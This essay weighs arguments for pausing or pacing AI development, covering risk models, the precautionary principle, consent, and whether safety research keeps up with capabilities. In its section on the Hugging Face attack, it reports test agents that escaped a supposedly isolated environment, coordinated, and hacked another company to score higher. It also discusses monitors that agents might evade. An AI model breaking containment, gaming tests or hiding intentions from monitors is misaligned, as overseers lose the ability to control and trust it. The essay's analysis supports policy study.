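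A pause can still be useful even if it creates an overhang. Gan's 12-month plan avoids the sudden acceleration by limiting how much of the accumulated computing power the laboratory may use for capability research. Those limits have to stay in force after the pause ends, so a proposal to pause is incomplete without a plan for restarting.

### What slowing down adds

Gan tests one policy that is close to the same-pace position and another that is close to pacing. The first shifts computing power from customers to safety research, raising safety's share of the total from 5% to 25% without slowing capabilities. In his main scenario, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 46%. The second also gives safety research 25% but cuts capability research enough to delay the final system by a year, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 16%.

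The same-pace policy removes about 56% of the hazard, and pacing removes about 87%. If the risk at full speed were 1%, about 0.44% would remain under the same-pace policy and 0.13% under pacing, so pacing's year of delay would prevent an extra 0.31 percentage points of risk. At the present death rate, about 0.76% of people would die in that year. Someone who counts only people now alive, and who believes superintelligence would have saved nearly all of those who died that year, should prefer the same-pace policy.

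If the risk of catastrophe is above about 2.4%, a year of delay prevents more expected deaths than it causes. This break-even point is lower if superintelligence would improve health less than assumed, and far lower if we also count future generations.

The break-even risk also depends on how productive safety research is. If research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the break-even risk is close to 5%. If research achieves nothing, the same-pace policy leaves the risk at 75%, and pacing raises it to about 80% because the laboratory spends longer running dangerous systems.

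## Precaution, irreversible loss and consent

Some supporters of a halt make arguments that do not depend on weighing expected gains against expected losses. One is that when nobody knows the odds of a disaster, society should make sure to avoid it. Another is that people can reverse a decision to wait but not extinction. A third is that AI developers have no right to endanger people who never agreed to the risk. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely can still accept any of these arguments.

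### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for dealing with uncertain dangers. Under the weak form, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying cost-effective protection. Governments adopted a version of this form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a United Nations statement on the environment. Under the strong form, nobody should go ahead with an activity that might cause serious harm until someone has shown that it is safe. Sunstein (2003) sums up the popular version as "Avoid steps that will create a risk of harm."

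Supporters of the same-pace position can accept the weak form, since safety work protects people before anyone has proved the danger. Only the strong form would require a halt. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, comes close to the strong form in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He argues that extinction would be so catastrophic that people should make sure its probability is "infinitesimal". If the world could coordinate perfectly, he writes, it could avoid any experiment with a non-trivial risk of creating an uncontrolled AI of human ability. He would not give up the technology for good, but he would accept a slightly later cure for cancer and use the time for safety research.

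Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, argues in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. Leaving it there might, in the worst case, kill more than 100 people a year, but removing it also carries risks, for instance if higher water bills lead some households to drink from untreated wells.

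A halt to AI development could also lead to catastrophe. People might die of diseases that more capable AI would have cured, humanity might lack a defence against an engineered pandemic, and enforcing a worldwide ban could start a war. The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that if we must prevent every possible catastrophe, however improbable, we must also avoid the preventive measure, because it too could lead to a catastrophe.

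Supporters of a halt can reply that extinction caused by AI is much more credible than extinction caused by a halt. This is reasonable, but it requires comparing the two probabilities, which the strong form of the precautionary principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Choosing the best worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to repair the precautionary principle in 2006 by limiting when it applies. Sunstein (2024) retells his example in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. If you choose A, you will either receive $100 or be shot. If you choose B, you will receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, B seems sensible because its worst outcome is far better. Choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad is called maximin. If you knew that A would almost certainly bring the $100, you might choose differently.

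Following the political philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner would use maximin only when people cannot assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes, care little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees, and could face outcomes they can hardly accept under the other options. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic. As Hopster puts it, we should not take precautions against "any dreamed-up catastrophe". This requirement also rules out the threat made by Pascal's mugger.

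The condition about probabilities holds at least in part, given how widely estimates of the risk from AI differ. But Sunstein distinguishes pure uncertainty from bounded uncertainty, in which people know only the range that contains a probability. Someone confident that the risk is between 1% and 50% may be able to decide without maximin. If safety work removes half of the risk and a halt removes nine-tenths, as in the earlier illustration, a halt is worthwhile throughout that range when the extra sacrifice it requires is below 0.4% of what is at stake, and nowhere in the range when it is above 20%. Uncertainty about the risk affects the decision only when the extra sacrifice is between those limits.

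Most people do not meet the condition about gains. A cure for cancer or dementia matters a great deal to someone who would otherwise die of the disease. Healthy people in rich countries come closer to meeting the condition, though they will not stay healthy forever. A temporary halt fits the condition better than a permanent ban, because most people now alive could still enjoy the benefits after a delay of a few years.

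Extinction is an outcome that people can hardly accept. But maximin favours a halt only if the worst outcome of halting is better than extinction. Suppose that, during a halt, a secret project could still build an unsafe superintelligence, or a pandemic that better AI would have stopped could kill everyone. Then the worst outcome is extinction either way, and maximin gives no reason to prefer a halt.

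A supporter of a halt could use the requirement of realism to break this tie. Extinction from AI is hard to dismiss as unrealistic because many AI researchers take it seriously, whereas extinction from an unstoppable pandemic may seem far-fetched. But it is also realistic that a secret project could undermine a halt. Gardiner's principle therefore supports a halt only if there is good reason to think it would work, and mainly for people who would give up little by waiting.

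Sunstein himself warns that maximin causes serious problems when avoiding the worst case would impose high risks and costs, create uncertain risks of its own, or eliminate large potential benefits, which he calls "miracles". A permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence might do all three.

Sunstein (2006) had earlier proposed a milder rule in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, that it makes sense to take precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future, and in some cases nobody can assign probabilities.

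All three reasons apply to superintelligence, but they do not specifically support a halt. Neglecting catastrophic losses and delaying too long are mistakes in cost-benefit analysis. A government that corrected them would choose the policy with the greatest expected value, which could be a halt, pacing or a large safety budget.

Other philosophers doubt that any formal rule can capture precaution. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* generalises earlier proofs that precautionary rules conflict with other principles of rational choice, and argues that the conflict remains when nobody can assign probabilities. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) replies to Gardiner that a handful of practices from navigation match our intuitions about precaution better than his principle does. A ship's captain in fog, for example, slows down, posts a lookout and stays well clear of rocks, but stops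 only in some situations. If precaution is like this, it supports pacing development at least as well as halting it.

### Keeping the option to stop

A better argument for caution starts from the fact that extinction is permanent. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) proposes that when regulators face an irreversible harm and know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the underlying idea in 1974 for decisions about developing wild land. A government can delay damming a valley, but it cannot restore the valley after flooding it. If it will know more next year, preserving the valley until then has an additional value, even for a government that does not mind taking risks.

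For example, suppose society can launch a superintelligence now or wait until the next period to decide. A successful launch is worth 100 now or 90 in the next period, and a catastrophe is worth −500. There is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never launch | 0 |
| Launch now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then launch | 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 500 = 31 |
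| Wait, learn whether the system is safe, and launch only if it is | 0.9 × 90 = 81 |

Launching now is better than never launching, but waiting to learn whether the system is safe is worth about twice as much. Waiting can be better even if the tests are imperfect. Suppose they never reject a safe system and catch a dangerous one with probability s. Waiting is then worth 31 + 50s, which is more than the 40 from launching now if the tests catch more than about 18% of dangerous systems.

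In general, if p is the chance that the system is dangerous, L the loss from a catastrophe and c the value lost by delaying a successful launch, waiting is better when

s × p × L > (1 − p) × c

If p is 1% and the other figures stay the same, the left side is at most 5 and the right side is 9.9, so society should launch now even if waiting would reveal everything. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the loss from delay were less than about 5. A small risk can therefore justify a pause when delay does little harm, the tests are good or the loss from extinction includes future generations, but not merely because extinction is irreversible.

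This argument uses expected values, but adds the value of deciding later, which is left out when the only options compared are launching now and never launching. Waiting also causes irreversible losses, since people die in the meantime. In the example, those deaths are part of c.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

The value of waiting depends on whether people learn anything while they wait. Economists who have studied this for new technologies in general give different advice depending on what they assume about learning.

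Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but could turn out to be harmful. In their model, people learn about the danger simply as time passes. The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the less likely one is, so more and more sectors should adopt the technology.

They illustrate this with a 20% initial chance of disaster, double the 10% median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also include milder harms. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors already using the technology then cannot switch back, and they suffer yearly damage of one to five times their output. If 20 years pass without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls from 20% to about 8% by Bayes' rule.

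Under these assumptions, the best pace of adoption is very slow. Full adoption takes about 40 years if AI raises the growth rate by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 if it raises it by 1.8 points. Solving their equation for the start of adoption gives a wait of about 18 years before any sector should switch in the slower-growth case, and about nine years in the faster one.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more productive technology should take longer to spread, because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Rapid growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so losing a few early years matters less.

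These results are a weak basis for halting the development of superintelligence. The disasters Acemoglu and Lensman consider include disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks, and an economy can partly recover from any of these. They also model the use of a technology across the economy, not research on more capable versions, so companies could follow their advice on adoption and still build a superintelligence in a laboratory. Their model is more useful as an argument for regulation, because companies that bear only part of the damage they cause will adopt the technology too fast.

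People often discover a technology's dangers only by using it. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that wider use of AI in one period makes society more likely to notice any harm before the next. Under this assumption, early adoption is a way to test AI if people can easily stop using it.

Suppose that full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, damage of 3, and that the second period counts nine-tenths as much as the first. Without learning, society should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below one in three. With learning, Gans's payoffs justify full adoption at any chance below about 49%, because society can give AI up after one bad period or keep a good technology. (The January 2024 manuscript prints the threshold with a sign error that would raise it to 90%.)

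If society cannot reverse adoption, adopting AI fully and immediately makes sense only when the chance of harm is below about 21%. If the chance is one in three, the best first step is to adopt AI halfway and see what happens. Even an irreversible technology can therefore be worth trying on a limited scale, if the trial reveals the danger.

This last condition is the main difficulty with superintelligence, because nobody can learn from a trial that kills everyone. Gans concentrates on job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can survive and study. Useful warnings about extinction have to come from weaker systems, as the attack on Hugging Face did. People can learn something valuable from continued development if weaker systems reliably show the same faults as stronger ones. But if a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to overpower people, its earlier good behavior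 is poor evidence of safety.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning in one model. A company chooses how far to scale up a technology that nobody can scale back. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, and it may also know things that the regulator does not. The regulator sets a ceiling at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology, based only on what it knows, and revises that ceiling as it learns more.

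Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule gives society a better guaranteed result than the speed limit, whatever the company privately knows and however much it likes risk. If the company goes slower than the limit because it expects to learn more, society gains as well. Other rules can match this guarantee, but the speed limit is the only one that a regulator would never have reason to abandon later, so a company has less incentive to test whether the regulator will back down.

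This result supports a ceiling on how far companies may scale the technology, but it doesn't establish how high the ceiling should be. A halt is a ceiling set at today's level, while a very high ceiling would hardly restrict anyone. The proof also assumes that the regulator can measure how far a company has scaled its technology and can enforce the limit.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a six-month pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack did little damage, so their judgment may still be right about the systems of 2023. But a good outcome so far doesn't show that the risk was worth taking, and the signatories were worried about later systems too.

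### Consent

A surgeon who operates on someone without permission does wrong even if the operation succeeds. Some supporters of a halt think AI developers are wronging everyone on Earth in a similar way, by putting them in danger without their consent. On this view, a 1% chance of extinction can be unacceptable even if the expected benefits outweigh the expected harm. Bengio points out that the owners of AI companies profit from speed while the rest of the world shares the risk.

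Nobody can ask everyone for permission, and societies do not usually require it. Drivers, airlines and power stations endanger people who never consented. But those people can vote for governments that set speed limits and inspect power stations, and they mostly share in the benefits. A more reasonable requirement is therefore approval of the risk by a legitimate public authority.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues on similar grounds against letting AI companies regulate themselves. Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies and compares them to bank supervisors. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to have supervisors, who would achieve little without the threat of heavy fines. He also expects evaluators to end up applying for jobs at the companies if they earn a fraction of what the staff do. This is a good argument for giving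 the decision to governments, but a government could still let development continue.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks, published the best-known demand for public consent, the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement's signatories, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, call for a ban on developing superintelligence. They would lift it only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build such a system safely and keep it under control, and only with "strong public buy-in".

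Both conditions have to hold, so the public could refuse a superintelligence that scientists considered safe. The statement does not define how much agreement counts as a consensus or as strong buy-in, or whether the public means each country's voters or the whole world. Without these definitions, a determined minority of scientists could keep the ban in place indefinitely, or a government could falsely claim to have met the conditions.

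### What the public has said

The Future of Life Institute also commissioned a survey of 2,000 US adults in September and October 2025. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The 64% includes people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept superhuman AI after proof of safety, so it does not show how many support either policy alone.

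A survey's wording can also affect the answers. Rethink Priorities, a research group, surveyed about 2,400 US adults in April 2023 and estimated that 51% supported a pause on some AI research and 25% opposed it. The polling company YouGov had found 58% to 61% support. Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the difference. Both organizations found more support for a pause than opposition, so wording alone is unlikely to have produced that result.

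Respondents to these surveys said which policies they preferred. They were not asked how large a risk of extinction they would accept, or to choose between a stated risk and a stated delay to new medicines. Someone who wants proof of safety may mean zero risk, or may only want companies to test their products properly. The results show that many Americans want more caution, but a regulator cannot learn from them whether a risk of 1% or 0.01% would be acceptable. They also don't measure the views of people in other countries, who would bear the same risk.

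### Limits on acceptable risk

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that AI's benefits could justify the risks if the risks were negligible, such as less than 0.001% a century. They favor developing AI slowly and carefully to reach that level. They answer the worry that each year of delay loses access to another galaxy by pointing out that extinction could lose access to all of them.

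Safety regulators use comparable limits for other industries. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of death as the most that workers should normally face, and one in 10,000 as the limit for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for society's benefit. It regards one in a million as broadly acceptable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses guidelines for how often a reactor's core may be seriously damaged and how often a large amount of radioactive material may escape before people nearby can leave.

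| Limit | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues' example for existential risk from AI | 1 in 10 million |
| Death of an individual, broadly acceptable level (Britain) | 1 in 1 million |
| Large early release of radioactive material, per reactor (US) | 1 in 100,000 |
| Serious core damage, per reactor (US) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Death of a member of the public, upper limit (Britain) | 1 in 10,000 |
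| Death of a worker, upper limit (Britain) | 1 in 1,000 |

People who call a 1% risk of extinction over a decade small are accepting far more danger than regulators allow from a factory or a power station. Such a risk gives each person roughly a one-in-1,000 chance of dying from it each year, which is ten times the British limit for the public, even before considering that everyone would die together. The suggested cap for each AI company, 1% a month, is looser still and adds up to about 11% a year.

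These comparisons show that existing practice favours caution, but they do not prove that Hendrycks and colleagues chose the right number. A nuclear plant competes with other ways of making electricity, so a strict limit does not leave people without power. There is no comparable substitute for a superintelligence that could cure ageing. Lowering the risk from 0.1% to 0.001% would prevent about 8 million expected deaths. If doing so delayed superintelligence by a year, and superintelligence would have saved nearly everyone who died in that year, the delay could result in around 60 million deaths. A limit as strict as 0.001% must therefore be justified by concern for future generations or by the claim that people have a right not to have such risks imposed on them.

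Nobody could show today that a superintelligence met the limit. Nuclear engineers can start from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI researchers have no comparable data, and the chance of a mistake in their safety argument would probably exceed one in 100,000. Enforcing the limit now would in practice halt development indefinitely.

### People who have not consented to delay

People who are old or seriously ill can also use the argument from consent against a halt. They did not agree to one, and it could take away their only chance of a cure. An older person has more reason than a child to accept the risk, but a ban would impose the child's preference on the older person, who might die as a result.

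One reply is that a halt does not make anyone ill, whereas launching a dangerous system would kill people who were otherwise well. Many people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. But a government that bans superintelligence is also acting, because it stops developers who might have produced a cure, much as it would by banning a promising drug.

A better reply to the comparison with surgery is that a patient may accept a dangerous treatment only for himself. Someone who is dying can reasonably join a risky drug trial, but he cannot insist that his neighbours take the drug too. Launching a superintelligence is like giving the drug to everyone, so lack of consent is a stronger objection to launching than to waiting, and the comparison is a poor guide to what a society may do.

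The sick still have a strong claim. If everyone could veto risks to their life, the healthy could forbid a launch and the dying could forbid a delay, leaving society no permissible option. The same problem defeats the strong precautionary principle. A fair public decision can consider both groups, but it will leave some people with a risk they did not choose. A government that chose a halt could reduce the harm to the sick by exempting AI systems built for narrow medical research, if those systems could find treatments without the general abilities that make superintelligence dangerous.

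## Whether safety work can keep pace with capabilities

If safety work can offset the danger from each new AI system, society may not have to choose between endangering healthy people and delaying treatments for sick people. This hope motivates the fourth premise of the same-pace argument, that safety work can lower the risk with less sacrifice than a halt and can advance as fast as capabilities. Whether the premise is true depends partly on what "as fast" means.

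### What "the same pace" could mean

A company's safety work could keep pace with capabilities in spending, for instance if the company put $10 billion a year into each. It could keep pace in growth, with safety measures becoming twice as good whenever the company's systems become twice as capable. Or it could hold the risk of catastrophe steady while capabilities rise. People who fear a catastrophe care about the risk, which can keep climbing even if the company matches both spending and growth.

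Suppose a company spends equal amounts on safety and capabilities. Its AI agents take a million important actions a year, and one in 100,000 goes wrong without anybody stopping it. Each failure has a one-in-100,000 chance of leading to catastrophe. Capabilities double with every generation, so the agents take twice as many actions, and each failure is twice as likely to be catastrophic because the agents are more powerful. Safety also doubles, meaning failures become half as frequent.

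| Generation | Actions a year | Failure rate | Failures a year | Chance that a failure is catastrophic | Yearly risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 2 million | 1 in 200,000 | 10 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.02% |
| 3 | 4 million | 1 in 400,000 | 10 | 1 in 25,000 | 0.04% |

After ten doublings, the risk is about 10% a year. To hold it at 0.01%, the company would have to cut the failure rate to a quarter, rather than half, with each generation. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how danger grows with capability. But capability can add to danger in several ways at once, so there is no particular reason to think that safety improving as fast as capability would be enough. Huang's forecast that AI companies will come to put most of their effort into verification is about spending, so we can conclude even less about risk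 from it.

Even a steady risk may be too high, because it accumulates. If each new generation of AI carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk over 20 generations is about 18%. If the risk instead starts at 1% and safety work halves it with every generation, the total never exceeds 2%. Keeping the total small therefore requires safety work to advance faster than capabilities.

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, a policy of slowing down technologies that raise the risk of extinction and speeding up those that protect against it. The policy does not require safety work to advance as fast as capabilities. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), which focuses on the order in which related technologies arrive. Some protective technologies make a dangerous technology safer, as a method for keeping an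 AI model honest would. Others defend against its harms, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA to stop people from making viruses that AI helped them design. Substitutes provide its benefits with less danger, as a program built only to find drugs might.

The order matters because society is unprotected until the protective technology arrives. If a reliable test for deception arrives two years after the first AI that can deceive its monitors, society is exposed for those two years, however quickly the test improves afterwards. The policy allows for slowing dangerous technologies as well as speeding up protective ones, so it does not favour the same-pace position over pacing. It also requires people to know which technologies are protective, which is often hard to tell for AI.

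### Why safety work might keep up

In Amodei's view, progress in capabilities has helped safety research by giving researchers far better models to study than they had a few years ago. He compares studying alignment on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

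That is a good argument against having stopped in 2023, but it does not clearly favour continuing at full speed now. If researchers can keep learning almost endlessly from current models, they could work for years without needing better ones. A supporter of the same-pace position would have to add that the most important dangers appear only in models nobody has built yet. That may be true, but it makes it harder to argue that safety work will be ready for those dangers.

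AI can also do some of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. The scale runs from level 0, where people work without AI, to level 5, where AI works entirely on its own. At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic's model Claude had reached level 4 for 26% of the measured work by August, up from less than 1% in February. AI took part in over 90% of the work but had not reached level 5 in any area.

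Anthropic is reporting these figures about itself, and it acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI-generated work is risky. A more serious limitation here is that the index covers AI R&D as a whole. AI assistance speeds up capability research as well as safety research, so a high score is no evidence that safety is catching up.

AI assistance could even widen the gap between capabilities and safety. An AI can work fastest where it can check its own results, and capability researchers often have a clear target, such as a higher test score. Some safety work has clear targets too. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems when it delayed the training of its next model in late 2026. But nobody has an equally clear test of whether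 a model has the right goals or only behaves well while people are watching, so automation will probably help security sooner than it solves alignment.

Monitoring is another area where AI can handle a volume of work that people could not. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automatic monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, and another system reviews the records later. The first monitor blocked over 21,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. The later review flagged one or two records per thousand, and about 50 urgent cases a week went to human reviewers.

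A company can therefore monitor an enormous number of agents with a small human staff. If it ran ten times as many agents and they misbehaved at the same rate, people would have about 500 urgent cases a week to examine, which is still manageable. However, these figures include only the misbehavior the monitors caught. The danger comes from what they miss, including any agent skilled enough to hide its intentions.

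### How much computing power goes to safety

Anthropic also estimated that safety work, such as alignment research, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluations, used about 6% of its computing power for AI R&D in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Anthropic calls its estimates conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on skilled people than on computers. One week at one company is also limited evidence about the industry, though few other companies publish comparable figures.

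Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Business Today and Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) report it as safety's share of the computing power used in AI-driven R&D. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, likewise gives a range of 6% to 12% for safety, depending on the type of research. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports it as AI-driven work's share of all R&D computing power, which would make it unrelated to safety. If the more common reading is right, Anthropic's AI agents put twice as large a share of computing power into safety as the company as a whole does, and further automation might raise the overall share.

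Neither percentage measures how much safety the company gets from its computing power. Nobody has measured that, so Gan had to assume it. Safety work is also hard to define. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop it in 2017 to make AI do what people want. It then made chatbots far more useful, which helped start the current commercial race. A method that makes a model follow instructions reliably will nearly always make it a better product too.

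Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a strict way to deal with this. They would have companies log all their computing work, publish how they divide it and let an outside auditor check. Any work that improves capabilities at all would count as capability research, even if it also improved safety. Otherwise a company that had promised to slow down could relabel its capability projects as safety work and carry on. Under this rule, part of Anthropic's 6% might count as capability research.

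The rule suits a slowdown, which aims to limit capabilities, but it would measure safety effort poorly. If training models to refuse dangerous requests also made them more useful, a company could stop that training and look no worse under the rule. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition and that deliberate misclassification is one of the evasions that worry them most. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with additional safeguards. That would be enough to expose a company that secretly ran capability research at full speed, but perhaps not to tell whether its safety spending had doubled.

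### Why safety work might fall behind

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in autumn 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Safety research at Anthropic would have had to double its speed to keep pace.

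Outsiders can't check the conclusion properly, so the public has to take the most important measurement of pace largely on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, which is a reasonable fear.

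The cause of the acceleration affects what could be done about it. METR attributed about 80% of it to AI itself, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Tadepalli argues that the true share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

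(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by about 46%. If computing power doubles too, progress is twice as fast.

The same equation shows how safety research could fall behind even if AI helps it as much as capability research. Suppose AI repeatedly doubles the effective labour in both, while the company doubles computing power only for capabilities. After three rounds, capability research runs at eight times its starting speed and safety research at about three times. This calculation extends Tadepalli's equation to safety research, which may need less computing power. Still, it suggests that a company relying on AI for safety research must also give that research a fair share of its computing power.

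AI companies have not always kept their promises to put resources into safety work. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years, to a new team working on how to align a superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had never provided the promised share.

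Anthropic has also weakened its commitments. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, promised to pause development if its models' capabilities grew faster than its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced that promise with published goals on which the company grades itself, as Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

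An earlier case is more ambiguous. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic also promised that before it trained a model requiring its third level of safeguards, it would define the fourth level and the tests that would show when a model was getting close to it. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards without having done all of this, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had superseded the promise, and that its current policy specified which capabilities would require the fourth level. The policy still lacked the detailed warning tests.

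Kaplan's reasoning has some merit, since one company's pause may achieve little while its rivals carry on. But it means that a voluntary promise to keep safety level with capabilities is likely to fail when keeping it would be expensive, which is when it would matter most. Companies do sometimes accept delays. OpenAI paused training on its latest model for a little more than two weeks in the summer of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, though only after its agents had attacked another company. In August, according to the same article, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models would go badly wrong from "very low" to "low". Better tests or greater caution could explain part of that change, but a company known for its spending on safety was still reporting a higher risk.

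Safety methods would also have to work at the first attempt on a system more capable than any that researchers had tested, because nobody can learn from a failure that ends in extinction or a permanent loss of control. Suppose methods work the first time on 90% of new systems. This is a good record if people survive the failures and can fix the methods. If failures can't be corrected, the chance of getting through five systems in a row without one is only 59%.

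### The attack on Hugging Face

The most informative failure so far happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents were taking a test of hacking skill in what OpenAI believed was an isolated environment. Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* describes how they reached the open internet, broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained information that helped them score higher. METR's separate investigation, published that August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test scored them, not to steal the answers.

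According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The test's containment and the separation between agents had both failed, and for about a week OpenAI did not know what its system had done.

One incident cannot establish a trend, and OpenAI did trace the attack, contain the agents and strengthen its controls, which is how safety work is supposed to progress. A defender of the same-pace position can argue that OpenAI learned from the incident before much harm was done. But the harm was small because the agents were not capable of much, not because OpenAI's safeguards limited what they did. If equally uncontrolled agents had been able to copy themselves widely and resist removal, they could have done serious harm in a week.

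### When safety measures make failure worse

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures could do more harm than good. (Cappelen and Hawthorne also co-wrote the paper on survival stories discussed earlier.) They present the argument as a puzzle, because its conclusion is hard to believe but anyone who rejects it should be able to say which premise is false.

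They ask us to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because without it she will soon fall and break a few bones, but with it she will fall from higher up and perhaps die.

The version about AI has four premises.

1. A safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
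2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails if we provide safety measures than if we do not.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we should not do it.

It follows that we should not provide safety measures. The argument does not apply to every precaution. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not make them more dangerous over time, so the second and third premises do not hold in that case.

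Optimists think safety can improve faster than danger grows, so that safeguards never fail. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this. They argue that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, such as the programmer who writes the safety code or the switch that cuts the power, and there is a limit to how reliable these can be. Safety also gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as hitting the innermost tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. Doing damage doesn't require such precision. If each tenfold cut in the failure rate took 12 times as much effort as the one before, offsetting a thousandfold rise in danger would take 1,728 times the effort.

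Cappelen and colleagues argue that even if AI improves safety as fast as it increases the danger, as an optimist might hope, the balance between the two will fluctuate, and the danger only has to get ahead once to cause a catastrophe. If it had a 2% chance of getting ahead each year, the chance of this happening at least once in 50 years would be about 64%.

These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they do not make a failure certain. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely will readily reject the claim that it is certain. They may find the first premise harder to dismiss, because its threshold of 10,000 deaths is far lower and many forecasters expect AI to cause some serious disaster.

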